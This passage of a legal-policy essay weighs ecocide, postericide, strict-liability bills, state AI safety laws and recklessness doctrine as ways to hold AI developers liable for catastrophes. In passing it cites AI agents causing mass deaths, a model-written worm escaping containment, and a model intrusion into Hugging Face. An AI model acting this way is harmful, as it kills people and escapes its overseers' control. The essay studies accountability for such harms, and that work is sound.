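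ICC members have spent most of their time for amendments on the crime of aggression. At a special session in July 2025, the Assembly of States Parties created a subgroup on that crime and scheduled a meeting for 2027 to review progress. Ecocide was still a proposal when the Assembly's latest annual session opened on 30 November 2026. Officials had moved the session from New York to The Hague because US sanctions and visa restrictions would have limited who could attend, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

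Those sanctions also raise doubts about whether the Court could handle a new crime. Weiss and colleagues want ICC lawyers to support the amendment, but they concede that the Court is "not well-equipped" for it at present. It would need environmental scientists and forensic ecologists, and it is already short of money. For an AI crime, it would have to hire people who could examine a frontier model, and compete for them with the companies it was investigating.

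### What the definition requires

The ecocide proposal appears in the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024), with a commentary from Vanuatu. Under the proposal, a person commits ecocide by acting unlawfully or wantonly while aware of a "substantial likelihood" that the environment will suffer severe damage that is also widespread or long-term.

Acts include omissions, and several small acts can count together. An act is unlawful if it breaks national or international law. The defendant must have known the facts that made the act illegal, but need not have known the law. Vanuatu suggests that the Assembly could allow a defence for people who took proper care, such as someone who relied on a permit that the issuing agency turned out to have no authority to grant.

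"Wanton" extends the crime to legal acts. Suppose a mining company has a valid permit to dump waste in a river. Its chief executive knows that the waste will probably kill everything downstream for decades, while the mine will employ thirty people for two years. The dumping is legal but probably wanton, which the text defines as "reckless disregard for damage which would be clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits. The prosecution would have to prove both that the foreseeable damage clearly outweighed the foreseeable benefits and that the executive recklessly disregarded this.

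Vanuatu's commentary defines recklessness more broadly than the Model Penal Code, which requires awareness of the risk. Under the commentary, someone who is too indifferent to consider the damage also shows reckless disregard.

That wider meaning applies only to the weighing of damage against benefits. The defendant must still have known that the damage was substantially likely. Vanuatu compares this standard to recklessness and *dolus eventualis*. It is easier to prove than the Rome Statute's usual rule, which judges have read as requiring awareness that the result is nearly certain. The text gives no percentage for a substantial likelihood. An executive who was utterly indifferent to the river and commissioned no study of it could also escape liability, because they may not have known that the damage was likely.

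Under Vanuatu's draft elements of the crime, ecocide is an endangerment offence. The acts must have been "substantially likely" to cause environmental damage, but a person can be guilty even if the damage never occurs.

Damage is severe if it involves very serious harm to any element of the environment, "including grave impacts on human life". It is widespread if it crosses a border, extends beyond a limited area, or affects an entire ecosystem, a species or a large number of people. It is long-term if it is irreversible or if nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time. The drafters chose a middle position between two treaties from the 1970s. One, on manipulating the environment for hostile purposes, applies if damage is widespread, long-lasting or severe, and the other, on conventional warfare, applies only if it is all three.

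Some AI disasters could fit the definition of ecocide as it stands. The environment includes the biosphere, so a prosecutor could argue that releasing a model likely to help someone spread a new disease among people and animals would be ecocide. An AI agent that flooded a river valley by opening a dam might also qualify. An agent that shut down hospital computers across a continent would be much harder to include, however many patients died, because a computer network is not part of the air, water, land or living world.

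### Criticisms and the drafters' replies

The word "wanton" has drawn criticism from opposite directions. One group of critics objects that the test puts human interests first. It includes Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law who wrote the 2021 response "Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of 'Ecocide' (That Isn't)". These critics argue that the law is meant to declare nature valuable in itself, yet it would let a company knowingly destroy an ecosystem if the destruction was legal and profitable enough.

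Darryl Robinson, a Canadian legal scholar, explains in "Ecocide – Puzzles and Possibilities" (2022) why the drafters needed such a limit. Environmental damage is part of ordinary life, and a crime of causing severe damage, with no further condition, could make people who take long flights international criminals. Vanuatu similarly notes in its commentary that housing, transport, energy and food production all do serious damage, and that often there is no less harmful way to meet the same need. The text is meant to exclude activities that are legal, socially useful, carefully run and less harmful than the alternatives.

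I find Heller's description of the test accurate, but his objection would be much weaker against an AI offence.

 Such an offence would exist to protect people, so nobody could complain that it put human interests first.

A more serious objection for AI is that the "wanton" test is vague. People are entitled to know in advance what is criminal, but under this test they would learn only at trial whether judges thought the damage clearly excessive. Vanuatu replies that the Rome Statute already has a similar test for the war crime of launching an attack that does excessive harm to civilians or the environment. That precedent is of limited help, because a commander weighs harm against a single military advantage, whereas the social and economic benefits in the "wanton" test could include almost anything. Judges also have no example to follow, because nobody has faced charges for the environmental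 part of that crime.

The European Law Institute, a research body, warned in 2023 that it would be difficult to prove that a defendant was aware the damage was excessive. Vanuatu's broad reading of reckless disregard partly addresses this problem, since it covers people who never considered whether the damage was excessive. Judges might not accept that reading, because it appears in the commentary and not in the proposed article.

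### What governments have enacted

While the amendment is pending, several governments have written their own versions. The European versions all use a stricter mental element than Vanuatu's text and require the act to be unlawful.

| Measure | Mental element | Damage | Can a lawful act be criminal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute proposal (2024) | Knowledge that damage is substantially likely | Likely damage is enough; severe and either widespread or long-term | Yes, if wanton |
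| Belgian Penal Code, Article 94 | Deliberate act, with knowledge that it causes the damage | Severe, widespread and long-term | No |
| EU directive, gravest offences | Intention | Widespread, substantial and either irreversible or long-lasting | No |
| Council of Europe convention, gravest offence | Intention | Irreversible, extensive and substantial | No |

*Ecocide à la Bruxelloise* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) traces how Belgium's offence changed from a close copy of the panel's definition. The government's legal experts kept "unlawful or wanton" and required only knowledge of a real probability of damage. During negotiations within the governing coalition, ministers removed "wanton" and required knowledge that the act causes the damage. An executive who thought a disaster 60 per cent likely and went ahead could be guilty under Vanuatu's text but probably not under Belgium's. The article predicts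 that the Belgian standard will be nearly impossible to prove.

Belgium's ecocide offence has been in force since 1 September 2026 and carries up to 20 years in prison, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Belgium's ecocide law enters into force*. Inside Belgium, it applies only to matters under federal control, such as the North Sea and radioactive waste, because the country's regions handle most environmental protection.

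The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1203* (2024) requires member states to punish a long list of environmental offences. Serious negligence is enough for most of them, and many cover conduct that is merely likely to kill someone or do substantial damage. But the gravest category, which a recital compares to ecocide, requires intention and actual damage, as International Law Blog's *Articulating ecocide and qualified environmental offences under the environmental crime directive* (2024) explains. Its maximum sentence must be at least eight years.

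The directive does not define intention. Some countries count *dolus eventualis* as intention, so the difference from Vanuatu's text may be smaller in practice than it appears in the table. The directive is also stricter about permits than Belgian law, because a permit gives no protection if the holder obtained it by fraud or corruption, or if it plainly breaches the relevant law.

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its *Convention on the Protection of the Environment through Criminal Law* (2025) for signature on 3 December 2025. The treaty mentions ecocide only in its preamble, and obliges states to punish acts committed "unlawfully and intentionally". Stop Ecocide International's *‘Tantamount to Ecocide’* describes the treaty's provisions on the most serious offences as closely reflecting the 2021 definition. The two are closer on the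 scale of the damage than on the rest of the offence, since the treaty leaves out the definition's references to wanton acts and to knowledge that damage is likely.

Outside the EU, Mauritius made ecocide a crime in April 2026, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, and two committees of Argentina's Senate approved an ecocide bill in June, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. Croatia's government sent an ecocide proposal to parliament in September.

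The European choices are discouraging for anyone who wants to model an AI crime on ecocide. European governments left out the word "wanton", so their crime covers only unlawful acts. It still covers many polluters, because environmental law has many permits, limits and bans. Few countries have comparable rules for frontier models, so a developer in a country without them could lawfully release a lethal system. A crime without the word "wanton" would not cover that release.

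### Postericide

The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon has proposed a crime closer to the fears about advanced AI. In "Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?" (2017), she calls it postericide and defines it as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the extinction, or near extinction, of humanity. Conduct can qualify even if nobody dies, because McKinnon treats the danger itself as the wrong.

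McKinnon starts from the purpose of international criminal law, which is to protect humanity as a whole from the gravest wrongs. Genocide is an international crime because destroying a people is an attack on everyone, not just on the victims. Conduct that could end the human species threatens every people at once, along with everyone who might live later. She concludes that international criminal law is incomplete by its own standards if it punishes the destruction of one group but allows people to risk the destruction of all of them.

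McKinnon had mainly climate change in mind. In a 2019 article for UNESCO's magazine, she called for the prosecution of people behind the organised denial of climate science. Her proposal is most open to attack here, because thousands of companies and governments contribute to warming, and it is hard to show that any one person's lobbying is fit to end humanity. Most climate scientists consider extinction an unlikely result of warming, though they expect enormous harm. Such prosecutions would also punish speech.

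AI avoids some of these difficulties. If a single system could cause extinction, one laboratory's decision to release it might be enough, and a release is an act rather than an opinion. But proof would be harder, because climate scientists can compare their models with measurements of temperature and with the Earth's past, whereas there is no record of AI systems causing extinctions. McKinnon's threshold is also so high that an executive who recklessly risked 100 million deaths would not be guilty of postericide, because more than 98 per cent of humanity would survive.

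One philosophical objection is that extinction would prevent future people from existing, and it is not obvious that a person who never exists has been wronged. McKinnon's proposal does not depend on settling this, because the same conduct also endangers everyone alive today.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recommended exploring whether deliberately or recklessly imposing a risk of human extinction could become an international crime, but he did not draft an offence. His recommendation covers every source of extinction risk. He considered AI the largest, and estimated about a one-in-ten chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe within a century.

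### An AI offence on the same pattern

None of the amendment proposals in the Assembly's 2024 report concerns AI. The following text is an illustration, made by replacing the environmental terms in the ecocide definition, and no government has proposed it:

*A person commits a crime who unlawfully or wantonly deploys an AI system, knowing of a substantial likelihood that it will cause severe and either widespread or long-term harm to human beings.*

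| Term | Meaning for ecocide | Meaning in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Any act or omission | Public release, release of weights, internal use, testing with a route to outside systems, or failure to withdraw a dangerous system |
| Unlawful | Against national or international law | The same |
| Wanton | Reckless disregard for damage clearly excessive to the benefits | The same, with harm to people in place of damage |
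| Severe | Very serious harm to any element of the environment | Mass death or injury, or the loss of services on which many lives depend |
| Widespread | Crossing borders, or affecting an ecosystem, a species or many people | Crossing borders, or affecting many people |
| Long-term | Beyond natural recovery within a reasonable time | Beyond repair within a reasonable time, even if the developer shuts the system down |

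Much of the structure works well. The two chief executives who released agents after the same alarming tests would both be guilty, although only one agent killed anyone. This assumes that they knew mass death was substantially likely and that judges accepted 300 people as a large number. Including omissions would cover a developer who discovers the danger after release and leaves the system running. Counting small acts together would help where a company weakened its safeguards in ten steps, none alarming by itself.

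The offence would also not cover lesser incidents. For example, OpenAI's staff would not be guilty of it for the Hugging Face intrusion, because there is no sign that any of them thought mass death was likely.

The hardest part of the ecocide model to apply to AI is the likelihood of harm. An ecologist can use toxicity tests and data from earlier spills to estimate what a tonne of cyanide will do to a river. Before an AI catastrophe, a court would have only laboratory tests of what a model can do and experts who disagree about what it would do in the world. Stop Ecocide International maintains that detailed knowledge of environmental risks is readily available to decision-makers. The developer of a frontier model, who may be the defendant, holds much of the equivalent knowledge about it.

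The EU directive offers a partial solution. It requires courts deciding whether environmental damage was likely to consider whether the operator lacked a required authorisation, how far the operator exceeded a legal limit, and whether regulators had classified the substance as dangerous. An AI statute could direct courts to consider a missing approval, a breach of a computing threshold or an independent evaluator's finding that a model was dangerous. This evidence would make trials more manageable, but how badly a developer broke the rules is only a rough guide to the chance of a catastrophe.

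The の words "substantial likelihood" may also exclude the risk at issue. Ord's one-in-ten estimate would alarm most people, but a judge could reasonably hold that a 10 per cent chance is not a substantial likelihood. The drafter could instead write "substantial risk", which would allow a smaller probability to count when the harm is enormous. That would bring the offence closer to the ordinary test of recklessness, but it would also raise the dispute over how that test applies when experts disagree.

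Weighing harm against benefits might be even more difficult. Developers say that their systems will cure diseases and make everyone richer, while critics say that the same systems could kill everyone. Almost no release would be wanton if judges took the promised benefits at face value, and almost every frontier release would be if they counted the risk of extinction without considering how unlikely it was. In an ecocide case against a mining executive, judges can at least count jobs and look at a map of the river. Under a workable AI offence, judges would have to adjust both sides for probability and ask whether the developer could have obtained most of the benefit more safely, for example by delaying the release until it had fixed a known fault.

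An AI crime would also be hard to get through the Assembly. The working group that examines amendments gives weight to whether a new crime rests on an existing prohibition in international law. Ecocide's sponsors can cite two treaties from the 1970s, the wartime provision in the Rome Statute and the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion. No treaty forbids the reckless deployment of AI, although international law bans some things a dangerous model might help people make, such as biological weapons.

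Supporters of an AI crime could try a treaty outside the Rome Statute. *Criminalising Catastrophe* (Mehta, 2026) examines a similar environmental proposal, which would add "environmental destruction" to a planned convention on crimes against humanity. States that joined would have to prevent and prosecute the crime themselves, so enforcement would not depend on an overstretched ICC. That convention would suit AI badly, because a crime against humanity must form part of a widespread or systematic attack against civilians, and a reckless developer is not attacking anyone. A separate treaty could drop that condition and require its members to punish reckless deployment in their own courts. It would not need 80 votes in The Hague, but it would achieve little without the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

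## The view that prosecuting individuals is the wrong tool

Sceptics doubt that prosecuting individuals would make the next AI release safer, whether the charge is an existing crime, a new one or an international offence. Their objections concern who gets the blame, when the law acts and who chooses the defendant. A reform that answers one objection may not answer the others.

### Whether a trial picks a scapegoat

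Canato (2025) argues in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that companies, engineers, policymakers and regulators all shape what an AI system does, and that its failures often reflect bad management higher up rather than one operator's mistake. Punishing an individual may then be a "merely symbolic response" that leaves the flaws in place.

Suppose the agent that opened the valves at the chemical plant reached the market through a series of small decisions. The finance team set a launch date, the head of testing cut the tests to meet it, and a manager left the worst result out of the summary that the chief executive signed. A jury may find that nobody knew enough to be reckless. If it convicts someone, that person's successor will work to the same launch dates. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, the safety driver was the only person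 to face charges, although the company had disabled the car's emergency braking.

Canato would replace most prosecutions with non-criminal strict liability. A company that broke a technical or safety standard would be liable without proof that anyone was at fault, or even that the breach caused the harm. She would also use restorative justice, in which victims, developers and regulators meet to establish what went wrong and agree on a remedy, such as a public apology or a commitment to change the system. That could work well for someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm. It seems less likely to work after 300 deaths, because taking part is voluntary and a company facing hundreds of lawsuits has good reason to say little.

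Her objection is also limited, because she would keep individual criminal liability where personal guilt is clearly established. A chief executive who read the full test report and overruled the safety team is not a scapegoat. The objection is much stronger against charging the engineer who ran the test.

### Judging the past and setting rules in advance

A manslaughter trial determines whether one person was reckless on one occasion. The verdict may come years later, when the model is obsolete, and American juries don't give reasons. Other developers learn that somebody went to prison but not how much testing would have been enough. A safety rule can specify in advance, for every developer, which tests to run, who must see the results and when to stop.

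*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan) makes a similar case against relying on lawsuits. It argues that finding out what the risks are may be the most urgent task in governing AI, and that most of the expertise is inside the companies. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes many laboratories for revealing too little about their safety measures and testing. Civil liability can make this worse by discouraging companies from investigating, as can a criminal test that requires awareness of the risk. How much the fear of prosecution silences people in practice is a separate question.

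This objection is a good reason not to rely on manslaughter alone. It is much weaker against an offence of releasing a model without approval, because that offence depends on a rule the developer could read before acting.

### Who chooses the defendant

The president appoints the US attorney general, and voters elect the attorney general in most states. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who is investigating OpenAI, was the governor's chief of staff before the governor appointed him. A defendant could cite that background to allege that the investigation is political, although the background alone doesn't make it so.

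A recklessness standard gives prosecutors wide discretion over whom to charge. If all the frontier developers release models with similar dangers, a prosecutor who thinks the risk unjustifiable could charge any of their chief executives, and might pick the one who had criticised the government. Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, warned in 1940 that when there are many offences on the books, a prosecutor can choose a person first and then look for a crime to charge.

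Recent events make the worry about politically motivated prosecution less theoretical. In September 2025 President Trump publicly urged his attorney general to prosecute James Comey, a former FBI director who had criticized him, and a grand jury indicted Comey within days. A judge dismissed the charges in November because the prosecutor who obtained them held her post unlawfully. The judge did not decide whether the case was vindictive.

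American courts offer limited help to a defendant who alleges selective prosecution. In United States v. Armstrong (1996), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who claims to have been selected by race must show that the authorities did not prosecute similar people of another race. The defendant needs some evidence of this even to obtain the government's files. An AI executive who alleged political selection would face a similar problem, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a prosecutor could nearly always point to some difference between them.

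Moving to civil law reduces the danger, because a civil suit cannot put anyone in prison and victims can bring their own. It doesn't remove the danger, because politicians also choose whom to sue. Another safeguard is to limit who can start a criminal case. In England and Wales, only the financial regulators, a minister or the Director of Public Prosecutions can bring or approve a charge under the offence for reckless bankers. An AI statute could similarly require an independent regulator to find a serious breach first. No drafting can fully prevent abuse by a government that controls the regulator.

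### Strict liability for catastrophe

The most direct civil alternative is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It would treat developing and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Anyone who carries out such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were.

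The bill applies to developers whose training runs exceed 10^26 computing operations, a figure that each state could change. Liability begins when a model causes one of the following:

- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The families of the 300 people killed at the chemical plant would have to prove that the model caused the deaths, but not what the executives knew. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If one company had trained the model and another had made it more capable, the families could recover full damages from either, and the two companies would then split the bill according to how much each had contributed. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for five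 years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Ordinary users, universities and businesses that merely build on the model would be exempt.

The bill contains no criminal penalty. A state attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, or more if critical infrastructure was disrupted. Individuals might also be liable, because the bill's definition of a developer includes any "person" who controls the company through day-to-day managerial authority over developing or releasing models. The definition excludes passive investors and board members without that authority, but a hands-on chief executive could owe damages personally. The drafters may not have intended this, since the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes liability as falling only on a small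 number of companies.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect AI developers from suits over mass harm if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Under such a law, victims' compensation could depend on the same disputes about recklessness that sceptics of prosecution hope to avoid by keeping cases out of the criminal courts.

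### When the damage is larger than the company

Developers already face civil claims under tort law, the general law of compensation for wrongful harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and that failing to do so is negligence. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes a computer worm during a test and the worm escapes through a weakness in the developer's containment; the victims could sue without any new statute.

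But tort law has gaps too. Ramakrishnan considers a model that repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging anything, forcing the owner to spend heavily on investigation and protection. He finds that current tort law offers the owner no remedy, and suggests that courts might create one by borrowing from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The Future of Life Institute argues that negligence is nearly impossible for victims to prove because developers keep the evidence inside their laboratories. Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower solution than strict liability. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it, he would let a jury infer, without further evidence, that the developer was careless. The developer could still try to show that it had taken proper care.

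He prefers negligence partly because the damage can exceed everything a company owns. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures, assuming the developer is strictly liable but can lose no more than its $5 billion.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus the developer's expected loss | Cost plus society's expected loss |
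|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A developer that cared only about its own money would choose the basic regime, even though the comprehensive one is about $1.6 billion better for society. Bankruptcy is equally bad for the company whether the damage is $6 billion or $200 billion.

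Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a jury would accept the advanced regime as reasonable, the developer can spend $50 million and escape liability, which is cheaper than the basic regime's $60 million. If a jury would accept only the comprehensive regime, the developer would have to spend $200 million, and the basic regime would be cheaper. On Ramakrishnan's figures, then, negligence gives the developer enough incentive to adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one, though he concludes that it gives a significant incentive to adopt either. He acknowledges that the problem remains severe under negligence too.

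After a first disaster, a company that expects a court judgment large enough to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it may rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up an insurance scheme for civilian nuclear power in the United States. But insurers normally cap what they will pay, and they may refuse to cover a risk whose size nobody can estimate.

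Ramakrishnan also suggests making directors and officers personally liable for damages if their company caused a catastrophe and had failed either to hire independent evaluators or to use a precaution that a comparable developer had adopted. Their personal wealth would cover only a small part of a $200 billion loss, and companies often insure their managers against civil claims.

### Reporting, audits and permission to proceed

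Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough, and that outsiders must be able to check a developer's precautions before anyone is hurt. American states have begun by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to send state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

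New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' article "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI," July 2026).

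None of these laws requires a licence to release a model, and neither California's nor New York's sets a prison term for an executive who breaks it.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face intrusion would not have qualified on that ground. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a congressional bill from Representative Lori Trahan's office, lists loss of control without requiring an injury. That definition is better suited to prevention, because regulators would hear about an escape before anyone was hurt.

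The stronger federal rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would let the government block or delay dangerous deployments, as Quartz (2026) reported. Developers would also publish a risk report every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. A later draft bill, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), would limit blocking to models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

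On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and control of the overall pace of development. None is about punishing individuals. Under rules like these, the worrying report on the chemical-plant agent would have gone to an outsider with the power to raise the alarm before the chief executive in that case could release the agent.

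The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls that wholly inadequate. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside the company. Amodei also has an obvious personal interest in laws that regulate companies without imprisoning their chief executives. That interest is a reason not to treat the absence of prison from his proposals as neutral, though it is no reason to reject the proposals, which would restrict his own company.

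### What happens when a company disobeys

Supporters of prosecution reply that a company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Even the model bill's $5 million fine, five times the maximum under SB 53, would be less than 1 per cent of annual revenue for any large developer that SB 53 covers. Sceptics can answer that bad publicity and damages cost far more than the fine, and that a company cannot budget in the same way for an order to withdraw a model.

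But an order works only if the company obeys it. If executives secretly keep a banned model running because they expect it to earn billions, a regulator that can only impose fines has the same problem it had before it issued the order. This is one reason safety regulation so often includes criminal penalties.

Nuclear power, which van der Merwe and colleagues use as a model for compulsory insurance, is a good example. Under section 223 of the Atomic Energy Act, a director, officer or employee of a firm that builds or supplies parts for a nuclear plant can go to prison for up to two years for a knowing and wilful breach of the safety rules. The breach must have seriously impaired a basic component, or could have done so if undetected, but it need not have caused an accident. The prosecutor has to prove that the defendant deliberately broke a rule, and doesn't have to persuade a jury that nuclear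 power is too dangerous.

Most of the alternatives therefore leave room for prosecution as a last resort. Van der Merwe and colleagues include criminal sanctions "in egregious cases" among the penalties for breaking safety rules. The new state laws may also expose individuals to criminal charges indirectly. In New York, knowingly filing a false document with intent to defraud the state is a felony punishable by up to four years in prison. An executive who lied in an incident report under the RAISE Act could face that charge, but it would not cover a reckless release that was reported truthfully.

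## Is it reckless to run a disputed risk of catastrophe?

If a company has reported a dangerous release truthfully, a prosecutor charging its executives will usually have to prove that the release was reckless. That is hard when experts disagree about the danger. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median answer was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

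To find recklessness under the Model Penal Code, a jury must find that the defendant consciously disregarded a risk that was both substantial and unjustifiable. Suppose a chief executive has good evidence that releasing a new model carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, which is the average over many such releases.

### Whether a 1 per cent risk is substantial

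The executive could argue that a 1 per cent risk is too small to be substantial, because the accident will almost certainly not happen. A lower court accepted a similar argument before *People v. Hall* (2000) reached the Colorado Supreme Court. Nathan Hall was skiing out of control at Vail when he flew off a knoll and killed another skier. The lower court threw out the manslaughter charge because Hall's skiing was not "more likely than not" to kill anyone.

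The Supreme Court reinstated the charge. It held that a risk can be substantial even if the chance of harm is well below 50 per cent, because a jury must consider how bad the harm would be as well as how likely. A person who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger takes a substantial risk, although the chance of death is only one in six.

The table also includes an ordinary drunk drive. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated from surveys that American adults drove after drinking too much about 147 million times in 2018. Crashes involving a driver over the legal limit killed about 10,500 people that year, or about one death for every 14,000 drives.

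| Conduct | Chance of a fatal result | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shot of Russian roulette at another person | 1 in 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| One drunk drive | About 1 in 14,000 | Usually 1 | 0.00007 |
| The release | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

The release carries 600 times as many expected deaths as the revolver. It is much less likely than the revolver to kill anyone, but still about 140 times as likely to kill as the average drunk drive. This suggests that a 1 per cent risk is not too small to count, though it doesn't prove that courts accept risks of one in 14,000 as large enough, because a driver who kills someone may have been far drunker or faster than average.

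The Colorado court did not tell juries to multiply the probability of harm by the number of deaths. Its examples compare death with minor injuries, so a defence lawyer could argue that the number of deaths is irrelevant. That would be strange, since endangering a city would then be no more serious than endangering one person. But if juries multiplied without any limit, every release of a powerful new technology would count as a substantial risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive is eight expected deaths, nearly 50 times the figure for the revolver, and hardly anyone could rule out a risk that small.

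England largely avoids this difficulty because its test, from R v G (2003), requires only that the risk was unreasonable to take. But Australian federal law requires a "substantial" risk, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions* sets out.

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan would also drop the word "substantial", because they think even a tiny risk is culpable if someone imposes it for a bad enough reason. In *The Essence of Culpability*, a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability* (2009), they begin with recklessness and rebuild the Code's ranking of mental states from it. They argue that culpability depends on the risk defendants believed they were imposing and their reasons for imposing it. In *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, a review of the book, Simons explains that they always require conscious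 awareness of risk and think the resulting harm should not affect punishment.

On this theory, guilt could depend on how likely an executive thought a catastrophe was. An executive who released a model for profit, believing the risk was 5 per cent, would be culpable, while a rival who released an identical model, sincerely believing the risk was one in a million, might not be. This gives executives a legal reason to be optimistic about the risk, in addition to the financial reason they already have.

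Findlay Stark, a legal scholar at Cambridge, argues that defendants are normally reckless only if they reasonably believe they are exposing others to a risk. On this view, an executive who irrationally feared that a spelling checker would end civilisation, and sold it anyway, would not be reckless. Stark allows an exception for people who overestimate a real danger. An executive who believed a release carried a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, when the evidence supported only 1 per cent, would still be reckless if running a 1 per cent risk was unjustified.

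Stark's condition is useful for disputed risks because it excludes invented probabilities without requiring experts to agree. A belief can be reasonable even if other competent people reject it. However, the condition does not address unreasonable optimism, because an executive who sees no risk has no belief in one for a jury to assess.

If nobody dies, it may help the developer that the people at risk cannot be identified. In People v. Griego (2018), a drunk-driving case, the Colorado Supreme Court held that a charge of attempted reckless manslaughter fails unless the defendant endangered "an actual, discernible person". Endangering the general public is not enough, the court said, because the offence would then have no clear limit. A model on general release endangers only the public at large until it does something specific, such as entering the control system of a particular chemical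 plant.

### Benefits, and the cost of waiting

A substantial risk may still be justified. The Colorado court's example is a surgeon whose operation has a 75 per cent chance of killing a patient who would certainly die without it. A developer could similarly argue that its model will save lives by improving diagnosis or speeding up drug research.

Releasing a model now should be compared with the safest practical way of getting the same benefit. Suppose three months of repairs would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills 10,000 people from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The delay would prevent 90 expected deaths. If the model would save 360 lives a year, the delay would also lead to 90 deaths that the model would have prevented, so the two would balance. A developer with solid evidence of a larger benefit would have a serious argument for releasing at once, but a developer whose model mainly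 wrote advertisements would not.

The judgement depends on more than the number of lives saved and lost. The surgeon's patient stands to gain from the operation and would normally consent to it, whereas people living near a chemical plant may never use the model and have no say in its release. A jury would probably want more than a narrow advantage before it allowed a company to risk their lives, and it would give little weight to profit.

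The Code's requirement of a gross deviation from law-abiding behaviour protects developers in close cases. An executive who honestly compared the risks of releasing now with those of waiting, and got the answer slightly wrong, should not be guilty.

### If a rival would have released anyway

Executives often argue that holding back would achieve nothing because a competitor would release a similar model. Suppose a rival has a model with a 0.9 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people, which amounts to 90 expected deaths. In the table, the two models' risks are assumed to be independent.

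| What the rival would do | Expected deaths if the developer waits | Expected deaths if it releases | Added by releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Release in either case | 90 | 190 | 100 |
| Release only if the developer waits | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Have an even chance of releasing if the developer waits, and none otherwise | 45 | 100 | 55 |

If the rival would release anyway, the argument fails, because the public then faces both dangers. The developer's release adds only 10 expected deaths if it replaces the rival's. Such a replacement is hard to show in an industry where companies usually respond to a competitor's model by releasing their own.

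The argument is stronger when both models pose the same danger. If a terrorist could get the same weapon instructions from either model, a second release might add very little risk. The argument is also stronger if the developer's model is safer than the rival's. A model with a 0.5 per cent risk that kept the rival's off the market would prevent 40 expected deaths.

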